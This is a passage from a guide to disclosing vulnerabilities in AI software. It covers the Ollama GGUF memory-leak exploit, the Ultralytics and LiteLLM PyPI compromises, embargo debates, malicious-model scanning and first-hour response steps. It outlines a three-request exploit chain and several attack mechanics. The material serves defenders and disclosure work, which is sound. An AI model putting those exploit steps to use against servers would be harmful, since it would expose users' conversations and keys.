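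The causes can also overlap. A maintainer with no time to investigate may close a report as out of scope because that is the quickest decision, which looks to the reporter like considered disagreement. Reporters can check by asking which rule puts the report out of scope. A maintainer who has thought about the problem can usually answer in a sentence, and one who closed the report in a hurry may reopen it.

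If the maintainers say they don't consider the problem a vulnerability, they have little reason to ask for secrecy, and the reporter can move the report to the public tracker. A reporter who still believes that strangers could take over users' machines should tell the maintainers so before posting there, and give them a final date to reconsider. This takes a week or two and leaves a written record of the disagreement, which a coordinator or CNA can use if the case reaches them.

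## Publishing the fix and warning users

Ollama's maintainers promptly fixed one flaw, the memory leak that Cyera reported to them on 2 February 2026. But users didn't learn until two months after the release that it fixed a serious vulnerability. Until then, the fix protected only people who happened to update.

### How the memory leak worked

The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, concerned the way Ollama converts model files. A GGUF file stores a model's weights in arrays called tensors and states the shape of each one. To convert a tensor to another number format, Ollama multiplied its stated dimensions to work out how many numbers to read. It never checked that the file contained that many. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes an attack that takes three requests:

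1. Upload a GGUF file with a tensor that claims to hold a million numbers but holds far fewer.
2. Ask Ollama to build a model from the file and convert its 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones. Ollama reads past the end of the tensor and copies whatever lies next in memory into the new model. This conversion loses no information, so the attacker can later recover the copied data.
3. Tell Ollama to upload the new model. Ollama accepts a web address as part of a model's name, so the attacker can direct the upload to their own server.

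None of these requests requires a login. The copied memory could include other users' conversations and the server's API keys. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed to the internet.

Cyera also states that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, but Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* and the official CVE record describe a default that accepts connections only from the same machine. If they are right, people who ran Ollama on a laptop with its default settings were safe from outsiders, and the warning mattered most to those who had opened their servers to other machines.

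### Ten weeks from the fix to the alert

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Ollama releases version 0.17.1 with the fix | 0 |
| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for a CVE identifier | 6 |
| 28 April | Echo, another CNA, assigns one | 63 |
| 2 May | Cyera publishes the attack in full | 67 |
| 4 May | The CVE record appears | 69 |
| 8 May | GitHub reviews its own entry | 73 |
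| 11 May | The NVD record gains product data | 76 |
| 27 July | The Go language's vulnerability database adds an entry | 153 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The release date comes from Hartmann, but Cyera recorded receiving a proposed fix on 25 February, a day after that release. Cyera also dates the CVE record to 1 May, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives 4 May. If MITRE's date is correct, instructions for the attack were public two days before there was a CVE record for scanners to use.

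The release notes for 0.17.1, which an update bot copied into a proposed change on GitHub (2026), list six changes. These include support for a new family of models, better memory use and web search, but the notes do not mention the memory leak. Someone with no interest in those features could reasonably have skipped the release.

Ollama acknowledged the flaw on 25 February and asked Cyera to obtain the CVE identifier. The next day Cyera suggested a GitHub advisory as a faster route than MITRE and warned that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix. Cyera's timeline shows no answer to this message or to a later reminder, and no public account from Ollama is known.

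The fix was a public code change titled "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid", which gave a good clue to any attacker following the project but no warning to ordinary users. The maintainers may have hoped that a quiet release would give users time to update before attackers noticed.

Waiting for an identifier caused most of the remaining delay. Cyera waited 55 days for MITRE to assign one, without success, then asked Echo, which assigned one within two days. If Ollama's maintainers had opened an advisory in February, they could have requested an identifier from GitHub and avoided MITRE.

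### What scanners and other projects received

Scanners can't report a flaw until it appears in a database they read. GitHub's *GHSA-X8QC-FGGM-MPQG* (2026) appeared about three hours after the CVE record, but GitHub took four more days to review it. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for warning projects about vulnerable components, doesn't send alerts for unreviewed entries.

On the day of GitHub's review, the update bot proposed updating Ollama in a project that used it as a component. The project was still on Ollama 0.3.6, many releases behind. The project's users would have to wait for its developers to accept the update and publish a new version.

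A project can include Ollama without using the faulty code. The Go database names the affected functions, so a tool can check whether a program calls them. But the entry for this flaw, OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), appeared five months after the fix and mentions only a possible crash. A developer who read only that entry wouldn't know that the flaw could expose passwords and conversations.

OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) links the CVE, GitHub and Go entries as one flaw. It doesn't include CVE-2026-5757, which CERT/CC used in a warning that probably describes the same leak. Someone who has installed the fix may therefore find CVE-2026-5757 and think it is a second, unpatched flaw.

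The severity rating also depends on where a user looks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists 9.1, or critical, under version 3.1 of the CVSS standard and 8.8, or high, under version 4.0. The 9.1 assumes a high loss of both confidentiality and availability:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)] = 5.18
- Score = 3.89 + 5.18 = 9.07, rounded up to 9.1

Red Hat published the same 9.1 as a preliminary score, but its written assessment describes the loss of availability as limited. The standard gives a low loss of availability the value 0.22, which would reduce the impact to 4.22 and the score to 8.2. All of these scores justify a prompt update.

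Updating can't undo a leak that has already happened. In a separate advisory, Cyera told operators of exposed servers to replace any keys and passwords that had been in memory. People who installed 0.17.1 in February for its new features fixed the vulnerability, but had no reason to change their keys until May. As of 4 May, CISA knew of no attacks, but this is only mildly reassuring because few operators would have been looking for an attack they had never heard of.

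### OpenClaw's advisories without CVE identifiers

Ollama's flaw got a CVE identifier but apparently no advisory from the project itself. OpenClaw was dealing with hundreds of private reports. It published more than 200 GitHub advisories in about three weeks, but 170 of them had no CVE identifier, according to *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026).

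A maintainer can publish a GitHub advisory without involving anyone else. To get a CVE identifier, the maintainer has to request one from a CVE Numbering Authority, do more formatting and wait. But many of the scanners and patch management systems that companies use rely on CVE records, so they can miss a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory.

VulnCheck, a CNA that sells vulnerability data, had customers asking about these flaws and tried to close the gap in bulk. It first contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't respond, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

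VulnCheck then called "dibs" on all 170 advisories. CNAs use this informal signal to tell each other that they plan to examine a vulnerability and perhaps assign it an identifier. MITRE objected that dibs applies to an individual vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, and that a CNA can't use it to claim all of a supplier's advisories. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format. It could still handle flaws individually, and it later supplied the CVE record for the download flaw in OpenClaw's Tlon plugin.

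MITRE's concern was reasonable because OpenClaw's advisories include duplicates and narrow problems, and a CNA that assigned CVE identifiers to all of them without checking would pass those errors on to every database that copies CVE records. But Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore called MITRE's refusal overly pedantic, since VulnCheck had volunteered to do the work. He added that many organisations disregard anything without a CVE identifier.

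Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL, asked why anyone needed CVE identifiers when OpenClaw's GitHub advisories were already public and documented. He would prefer several equal sources to one central list. That would suit a company whose tools read all the sources, but a company whose scanner reads only CVE records will miss the advisories, however well OpenClaw's maintainers write them.

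GitHub's advisory database also has a backlog. Gooding cites a 2024 investigation from the University of California, Irvine, which found more than 213,000 unreviewed advisories and estimated that GitHub would need about 95 years to clear them. A 2026 study led by researchers at Brazil's Fluminense Federal University found that GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of more than 288,000 advisories.

The 8% figure includes unreviewed entries that GitHub copies automatically from the NVD, many of them about software that Dependabot doesn't cover, so it is a poor guide to a new OpenClaw advisory's chance of review. GitHub has reviewed a much larger share of OpenClaw's advisories. According to *Agents on the Patch Path*, it had reviewed more than 600 of them by late September, so Dependabot could warn projects about those flaws.

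Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, used OpenClaw to build a public tracker that compares OpenClaw's advisories with CVE records every hour. The tracker also covers the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, because a database may list a flaw under any of the three. Other researchers pointed out that readers could mistake the number of advisories for the number of unpatched flaws, so Gamblin added the version that fixed each flaw.

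### More reports and slower records

On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on finding vulnerabilities with AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they now received at least ten times as many reports. Others described surges in requests for CVE identifiers and backlogs in publishing the records.

Daniel Larson of CISA said the CNAs that handle flaws nobody else covers are under pressure. AI tools now find problems in abandoned projects and obscure components, where it is unclear who should assign the identifier. These CNAs also depend on the software's makers to confirm technical details, and the makers are overloaded too. A similar queue at MITRE could explain the 55-day wait for Cyera's request, though Larson wasn't discussing that case.

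Gamblin warned the forum against describing the growth in CVE identifiers as an apocalypse. He argued that an identifier is only a name and that the increase partly reflects better reporting. Only a small fraction of the flaws need urgent action. He would rather measure how many flaws attackers exploit and how well organisations repair them.

His colleague Ben Edwards saw signs of recent growth in the number of records that CNAs publish, but cautioned that people still have to review each finding before it is published. The number of published records is therefore a poor measure of the backlog. If reviewers are working at full capacity, that number can rise slowly while the backlog grows quickly.

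The participants may have felt more strain than most because about half worked on receiving or checking reports, and 44% on assigning identifiers or publishing records. The organisers treated their poll as a trial for a broader survey.

Chris Nims of the bank Capital One recommended fixing flaws quickly instead of debating whether attackers can exploit them. The bank uses AI to write fixes, and people review them before release. About 80% of the fixes need no changes. Users can do the equivalent by updating on a regular schedule. Someone who updated Ollama every month would have been safe from the memory leak by late March, even without a warning.

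Automatic updates carry risks too, as the flaws in Ollama's Windows updater showed. Users who turned off automatic downloads as a precaution then needed someone to tell them when to update manually.

### Whether keeping a flaw secret still helps

Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language. He taught new members that vulnerability reports deserved a prompt answer and credit, even though maintainers may ignore other feedback. He reasoned that researchers were offering hard-to-find knowledge and keeping it confidential until a fix was ready.

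Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that AI has made both much less valuable. Maintainers and attackers can now run the same models as researchers. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. Valsorda had recently thought that curl's month-long pause on vulnerability reports went too far, but by the time he wrote the essay, he could no longer argue that answering such reports was the best way to protect users.

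Ollama's memory leak offers some support for this view. CERT/CC credits its warning to Jeremy Brown, who found the flaw with the help of AI. CERT/CC contacted Ollama on 9 February, one week after Cyera did. If the two reports describe the same flaw, at least two parties had found it before a fix existed, so keeping Cyera's report secret would not have prevented others from knowing about it.

But CVE-2026-7482 also shows what a good reporter can add. Cyera confirmed that the fix worked, explained why users needed a warning, and spent two months getting an identifier. If the maintainers had run an AI scan themselves, it would have found the error but done none of this other work.

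Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of the OCaml compiler, is more concerned about what happens once a fix becomes visible. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), he says that releasing a fix within a week or two of sharing the patch for discussion used to be reasonable, but this time his website received probes for the same type of flaw within about ten minutes. The timing could be a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try common attacks on websites.

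According to Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of what it involved. He could have used the attack well before the public patch was available. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster patching and release.

People can make the same inference without AI. While repairing a kernel flaw known as Dirty Frag in May 2026, Linux developers published the fix without explaining its importance and shared the security details only with a closed group. *vulnerability embargos are dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes how an outside researcher saw the change, recognised the flaw and published it. The researcher called it "Copy Fail 2", so it briefly looked like a separate vulnerability.

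Maintainers on the oss-security mailing list disagree about how to handle embargoes for flaws found with AI. Stanley, whose projects already limit embargoes to 90 days, was tempted to drop them for such flaws. He worried, among other things, that AI companies might train their models on private reports that maintainers pasted into a chatbot. After the discussion, he still planned to urge colleagues to be careful with shared AI services during an embargo.

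Dahlman (2026), replying to Stanley, considered leaks through training unlikely to matter, because training a model takes much longer than the list's 14-day limit on secrecy. He also wanted to distinguish between flaws that a small model can find on a home computer and those that cost an AI company tens of thousands of dollars to find. He thought ending embargoes would not reduce the work, because each sudden publication interrupts maintainers, and that projects should save such interruptions for real emergencies.

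The easier a flaw is to find, the more likely somebody else is to find it during the embargo. In a simple model where somebody else has the same chance r of finding it each day, the chance that at least one other person finds it within n days is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Chance of discovery per day (hypothetical) | 14-day embargo | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 9% |
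| 1% | 13% | 26% | 60% |
| 5% | 51% | 79% | 99% |

Shortening the embargo from 90 days to 30 gains little if the flaw is hard to find, and it may rush the fix. If the flaw is easy to find, someone else will almost certainly find it during a 90-day embargo, but there is about an even chance that nobody will within two weeks. Whoever finds it may be a researcher who reports it instead of exploiting it. Nobody knows the daily chance that someone else will find a given flaw, but two independent reports in one week suggest that it is high.

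The model covers only the time before a fix becomes public. After that, attackers can study the code change, so the argument for keeping users uninformed is much weaker. Ollama's fix became public in February, but users got no explanation until May, so attackers could study the change while users remained uninformed.

### Warning some users before others

Some projects tell selected organisations about a flaw before publishing it, so that those organisations have time to prepare. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced such a scheme on 20 August 2025. At first, the scheme was open only to distributors of open-source operating systems.

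Distributors are a sensible group to start with because many people install software through them. A distributor has to adapt the fix to its own version of vLLM, build a new package and test it. If it starts only when vLLM publishes the advisory, attackers can read the details while its customers are still exposed. A few days' notice lets the distributor release its update on the same day as vLLM.

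vLLM has since opened the scheme to some other organisations, which protects more users on the day of publication. A small business that installs vLLM directly could still be exposed for longer if its administrator doesn't see the advisory at once.

The early-notice scheme probably can't hide a moderate flaw from attackers, because vLLM's developers normally fix those in public. Recipients of the notice mostly learn which of many public changes matters for security. As AI tools get better at recognising such changes, the developers will need to send the notice before the fix is public or publish the advisory sooner after it.

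### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

European Union law now sets deadlines for some warnings. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, has applied since 11 September 2026. It covers manufacturers, which include companies that supply software commercially. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must:

- send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours;
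- send them a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy;
- inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

Severe security incidents have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

A company that sells a product containing vLLM is a manufacturer even if it didn't write the faulty code, but volunteers who give their software away outside any commercial activity are not.

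The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards and exempts them from fines. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use but aren't its manufacturers. A steward must have a security policy that covers the handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. But the article that creates these duties applies only from 11 December 2027, so on a literal reading stewards don't have to report yet.

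The September deadlines would not have forced an earlier warning about Ollama's memory leak, because nobody knew of any attacks. But from December 2027, once a security update is available, the manufacturer will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and what users should do, though it may delay this in justified cases. Release notes like those for version 0.17.1 would presumably not be enough. The rule would cover Ollama itself only if its developers supply the free program as part of a commercial activity.

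## Reporting compromised packages and malicious model files

Whoever finds malware uploaded under a project's name should warn the public immediately and ask the package index or model hub to remove the file. Secrecy doesn't help, because the attacker already knows about the malware and each new download can add a victim. Once warned, users can protect themselves by not installing the package.

If the attacker got in through a vulnerability in the project's release system, that vulnerability may still be worth keeping secret until the maintainers fix it, because other people could exploit it.

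### The Ultralytics compromise of December 2024

Ultralytics is a Python library for recognising objects in images, and many image-generation tools include it. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the researcher Adnan Khan reported in August 2024 that a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflows let outsiders run commands through text they supplied. The maintainers fixed the flaw the same day, but another change brought it back ten days later.

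On 4 December an attacker used the flaw by opening two pull requests whose branch names contained commands. This put a cryptocurrency miner into version 8.3.41, which appeared on PyPI, the Python Package Index, at 20:51. (All times here are in UTC.)

The first known complaint went to Google Colab, a service for running Python code online, rather than to Ultralytics. At 23:46, a user reported that Colab had blocked their account for cryptocurrency mining. At 05:34 the next morning, someone opened an issue on Ultralytics' GitHub page because the package on PyPI differed from the source code. A minute later, a user of an add-on for ComfyUI reported mining there. Developers used the Ultralytics thread to diagnose the attack and share precautions, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it drew over 150 interactions.

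The compromised Ultralytics release was removed from PyPI at 09:15, 3 hours and 41 minutes after the discrepancy report, according to the PyPI audit log reproduced in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024). Deleting a file from PyPI doesn't uninstall it from anyone's computer, and users of another project reported cryptocurrency mining 24 minutes after the removal.

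The maintainers then published version 8.3.42, which also contained the miner and stayed up for an hour. Ultralytics' founder, Glenn Jocher, wrote in the thread that the malicious code seemed to have entered during the release process, and that the project had stopped automatic releases (TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*).

On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. This time they bypassed GitHub and used an old PyPI access token that the project had never revoked. Khan identified both as malicious at about 04:00, but they remained available for another six hours.

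Version 8.3.45 of the Ultralytics package sent the user's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys, to a web page the attacker had set up. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues retrieved the page's records for *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (2024). The first data arrived 51 seconds after the release was uploaded. Linux machines used up the page's limit of 100 requests within another 43 seconds, too soon for anyone to have reported the release in time to protect them. The researchers traced these requests to about 50 runs of the malware, 44 of them in GitHub Actions, where projects build and test their code automatically.

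Version 8.3.45 stole data, so the project's users had secrets to replace, and William Woodruff of Trail of Bits was wrong to tell Ultralytics it had been "very lucky" that the attacker installed only a miner. He had better grounds for disputing the project's advisory, which described a sophisticated attack that bypassed PyPI's system for signing releases. The signatures on the first two malicious versions were valid and correctly showed that the project's own workflow had built the files, which helped investigators find the tampering. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) adds that the later two versions had no such record, which suggested that the attacker had used the old token to upload them.

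### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. The malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Each copy started another until the computer of an engineer at the company FutureSearch ran out of capacity. The engineer's code editor had downloaded LiteLLM automatically as part of a plugin. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's investigation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code at first wrongly attributed the crash to its own background processes and incorrectly described the suspicious commands as normal. The engineer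 kept asking, and Claude Code found the malicious file 27 minutes after the investigation began.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload version 1.82.8 |
| 11:40 | FutureSearch identifies the malware |
| 11:48 | A user called isfinne opens a public GitHub issue |
| 11:58 | FutureSearch emails PyPI, and LiteLLM's maintainers two minutes later |
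| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning on its website |
| 12:49 | The attackers close the GitHub issue from a maintainer's account |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| 16:15 | A formal advisory appears |
| By 20:15 | PyPI has removed the bad versions and lifted the quarantine |

The quarantine time follows from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which gives the total exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which matches FutureSearch's email at 11:58.

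Other accounts give a much shorter exposure time. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and dates the quarantine to 11:25. But a FutureSearch engineer downloaded the malicious file from PyPI at 11:58 to check that it was still there, so PyPI's figure is more credible.

FutureSearch counted about 47,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 46 minutes it covered, while PyPI counted over 119,000 in the full period. Someone who installed LiteLLM at noon could have read the shorter timeline and wrongly concluded that they were safe. LiteLLM's notice reduced this risk by asking everyone who installed or upgraded between 10:39 and 16:00 to check whether they were affected.

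#### Spam in the issue thread

The attackers controlled the GitHub account of a LiteLLM maintainer, Krish Dholakia, and used it to close the public issue 61 minutes after it opened. They also flooded the thread with spam. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that 293 of the 334 comments were spam, posted by 123 accounts that repeated eight phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" Many accounts belonged to real developers and were at least six years old, so a filter for new accounts would have missed them. Boost Security suspects the attackers had stolen the owners' login details.

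The spam made it harder for users to find advice and confirm that the warning was real. People discussed the attack elsewhere, including in a second GitHub issue and a Python forum thread, *liteLLM compromised?*. Coopersmith (2026) relayed both issues to the oss-security mailing list in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* at 21:53, almost nine hours after the quarantine. The formal advisory, PYSEC-2026-2, also came about three hours too late to prevent any downloads, but it could still help scanners find installed copies.

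The spam probably didn't delay the removal much. PyPI had received 13 reports through its own "Report project as malware" feature, which the attackers couldn't close, and it quarantined LiteLLM about 22 minutes after they closed the GitHub issue. If users had posted only there, PyPI's staff might have taken much longer to notice.

PyPI and LiteLLM both trace the theft of LiteLLM's credentials to Trivy, a security scanner that TeamPCP had compromised days earlier. The link is not certain. Boost Security considers it likely but found only a clean version of Trivy in the automated LiteLLM test runs it sampled. One of those tests had access to more than 230 secrets, so the maintainers had good reason to replace all of them without waiting for proof.

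### How quickly PyPI can act

The table compares the two attacks with one on Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services that the same campaign compromised. For Ultralytics, "first report" means the first public report to the project or, for the last two versions, Khan's announcement. For the others, it means the first report PyPI received.

| Release | Upload to first report | First report to removal or quarantine | Total |
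|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 8 h 43 min | 3 h 41 min | 12 h 24 min |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 | 2 h 18 min | 6 h 9 min | 8 h 27 min |
| Ultralytics 8.3.46 | 1 h 33 min | 6 h 9 min | 7 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

Quarantine lets PyPI's administrators mark a project as potentially harmful and stop people from installing it easily while they investigate (PyPI (2024)). PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted researchers, and when a project's reports carry enough weight, it is quarantined without an administrator, as Telnyx was. The Telnyx quarantine took longer than the response to LiteLLM, but perhaps only because fewer people use Telnyx and could report it.

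Lowering the weight of reports needed to quarantine a package would speed up the response but make mistakes and abuse more likely. LiteLLM's quarantine lasted about seven hours, so someone who could trigger a similar one with a few false reports could make a popular package hard to install for much of a working day.

Even a quick response leaves many people exposed. The malicious LiteLLM versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, which implies about 56,000 downloads between the first report and the quarantine. The number of affected machines is unknown, because one machine can download a package repeatedly. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

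PyPI therefore recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, say, three days. No release in the table stayed available for nearly that long. Users discovered the first compromised Ultralytics release and LiteLLM 1.82.8 because the malware overloaded their computers, and nobody would notice malware this way if everybody waited. However, security researchers also scan new packages for PyPI and can find malware without being infected. A cooldown can also delay urgent fixes, though Dependabot ignores it for security updates by default.

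FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. This PyPI feature replaces long-lived upload tokens with short-lived ones tied to a project's release workflow. It would have made a stolen token less useful, but Ultralytics was compromised even though it already used the feature. The attacker first corrupted the project's workflow, then found an old token from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing.

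### Malicious models on Hugging Face

The owner of a malicious model on Hugging Face can hide a public report about it, and may be the attacker or someone whose account the attacker has taken over. Anyone reporting such a model should therefore also email Hugging Face's security team, just as LiteLLM's users needed to reach PyPI directly. It is unclear how quickly Hugging Face usually removes a malicious model after such a report.

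Hugging Face also scans files whenever someone uploads a change. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face uses ClamAV to look for known malware, PickleScan for dangerous pickle files, and TruffleHog for exposed passwords and keys. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Users see the result as a badge on each file. Of the five hubs in the study, only Hugging Face had documented automated scanning as of October 2025.

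Nobody knows how often these scanners raise false alarms or miss malware. They raised at least one false alarm during the Ultralytics attack. A user pointed out that Hugging Face had flagged several of the project's models. Schulz and colleagues examined the warnings from PickleScan and Protect AI's Guardian and concluded that the models were harmless. The scanners had reacted to `getattr`, a common Python function that the models used for a legitimate purpose. Someone investigating the miner could easily have taken the warnings as evidence that the attacker had tampered with the models too.

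A clean scan can also mislead. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two similar tools on models that come with their own Python code. The tools flagged nothing in the code that runs when a user loads a model. They may not have missed anything, since the researchers hadn't confirmed that any of the code was malicious. But such tools mainly inspect saved model files, so a good badge is weak evidence that the accompanying scripts are safe.

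### Models that run their own code

Siddiq and colleagues wanted to know how many models need such scripts and what risks they carry. They listed every repository on five hubs and selected those with a "custom code" tag or with files that the loading software normally runs. They included every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

| Hub | With custom code | All repositories | Share |
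|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The total of about 46,000 probably counts some models twice, because OpenCSG can copy repositories from other sites. The low share on Hugging Face also understates how often people encounter these models. The researchers give the example of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

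These repositories contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced which functions call which others and kept the 67,009 files that could run during loading. They then searched those files with three tools that look for insecure code and with YARA, which looks for patterns associated with malware. These are the results for Hugging Face:

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding | Share of the tool's findings |
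|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | An `assert` statement, usually a minor weakness | 78% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.6%) | A NumPy function used with PyTorch | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.2%) | A comparison that could reveal a secret through its timing | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (7.0%) | A pattern for a 3D graphics format | 83% |

Few of these findings would justify an emergency report. YARA's matches mostly identified file types, and the researchers saw no clear evidence of malware in them. Many of the warnings about secrets may come from the word "token", which means a kind of password in security but a piece of text in a language model. For example, Bandit produced 10,097 warnings about passwords written into the code, and some of them may refer to the symbol that marks the end of a sentence.

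The researchers cite an earlier estimate that about 91% of Bandit's warnings are correct. Even if that holds for model code, a correct warning about an `assert` statement is rarely urgent. Semgrep's findings deserve more attention because many involve pickle files or other ways untrusted code can run.

#### What developers misunderstood

Users of Transformers agree to run a model's own scripts by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The scripts then have the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. None of the five hubs fully isolates this code.

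Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions about this setting and its PyTorch equivalent on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face. They found three recurring mistakes:

- Many users thought the setting only allowed the library to load descriptive information about the model. It allows the library to run code.
- Some confused it with choosing a particular revision of a model, and believed that doing one automatically did the other.
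- Others assumed that it worked the same way for every model and library.

Confusing trust in a publisher with fixing a revision is especially risky. If an attacker takes over a trusted publisher's account, users who have only enabled the trust setting may run the attacker's new scripts, while those who have fixed the revision keep getting the old ones. Fixing a revision doesn't make its code safe, so somebody still has to read it.

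The study can't show how common these mistakes are because the researchers searched for posts that mentioned the settings, which people are more likely to write when something has gone wrong. Two researchers also agreed only moderately on which posts were relevant (a kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

### What to do in the first hour

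Someone who finds malware in a package or model should take these steps in order. If a colleague can help, they should start on step 7 at once.

1. Disconnect the affected computer from the network and close any program that installs packages automatically. FutureSearch's engineer removed the malware, then reopened the code editor and triggered it again.
2. Save the evidence before deleting anything: the package or model file, its exact version and checksum, the installation logs, a list of running processes, and the times in UTC. Don't run the file again.
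3. Report the file to the index or hub. On PyPI, use "Report project as malware" and email the security team. Name the malicious file and explain what it does.
4. Download a fresh copy in an isolated container, without running it, and check whether the source repository has a matching release. FutureSearch did this before contacting PyPI, 18 minutes after identifying the malware. At the average rate, that was time for about 14,000 downloads.
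5. Contact the maintainers in at least two ways, since an attacker may control one of their accounts.
6. Post a warning on the project's issue tracker and somewhere the attacker can't edit it, such as your own website or a public security mailing list. Give the affected versions, how to check for them, what the malware steals and what you haven't confirmed. Don't guess when the danger ended. Correct the post as you learn more, as FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) did at 12:30, when it added version 1.82.7.
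7. From a clean computer, replace every password and key that the affected one could read.

Maintainers who receive such a report have their own list, which draws partly on PyPI's advice after the Ultralytics attack:

1. Stop automatic releases and revoke every token and login session that could publish one.
2. Save the build logs, the signing records and a copy of the malicious release.
3. Delete the malicious release and tell the index's security team.
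4. Post what you know in public, including the last version you have checked and found clean. If the attacker may still control the project's GitHub account, post it elsewhere too.
5. Replace all other long-lived secrets, even those that seem unaffected.
6. Don't publish a new version until you know that the release process is clean. Ultralytics released another infected version within four hours of removing the first, while LiteLLM paused all releases and had a clean one ready by 30 March, six days after the attack.

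## Reporting harmful model behaviour and dataset problems

Someone who finds malware in a model file can ask the hub hosting the file to remove it. When a model gives dangerous, biased or private information, the file may be what the developer meant to publish, and most of the model's other answers may be useful. The developer first has to decide whether the bad answer is a flaw.

### When a bad answer counts as a flaw

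*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as "unexpected model behavior that is outside of the defined intent and scope". The intent is what the developer says the model is for, and the scope sets the model's limits and lists its known weaknesses. Both belong in the model card, the document that accompanies a published model.

Under this definition, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one model and acceptable in another. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had an extensive model card, with an early Mistral model, which was meant for other developers to build on and had a card with very little information. A tester can hardly show that a model falls short of what its developer promised if the developer promised nothing, so developers benefit from promising less.

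*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also covers violations of implicit policies. A developer can't avoid it by leaving the card blank, but a reporter and a developer may disagree about what the implicit policy was.

Even when a developer clearly promises how a model will behave, everyone expects it to make some mistakes. A report of one email that a spam filter missed is of almost no use to the developer. Thousands of missed emails may only mean the filter needs new training data. A simple method for getting any email past the filter is much more useful to report. At the other extreme, some outputs are so harmful that a single case is too many. Cattell and colleagues think developers have to judge case by case where a failure falls between these extremes.

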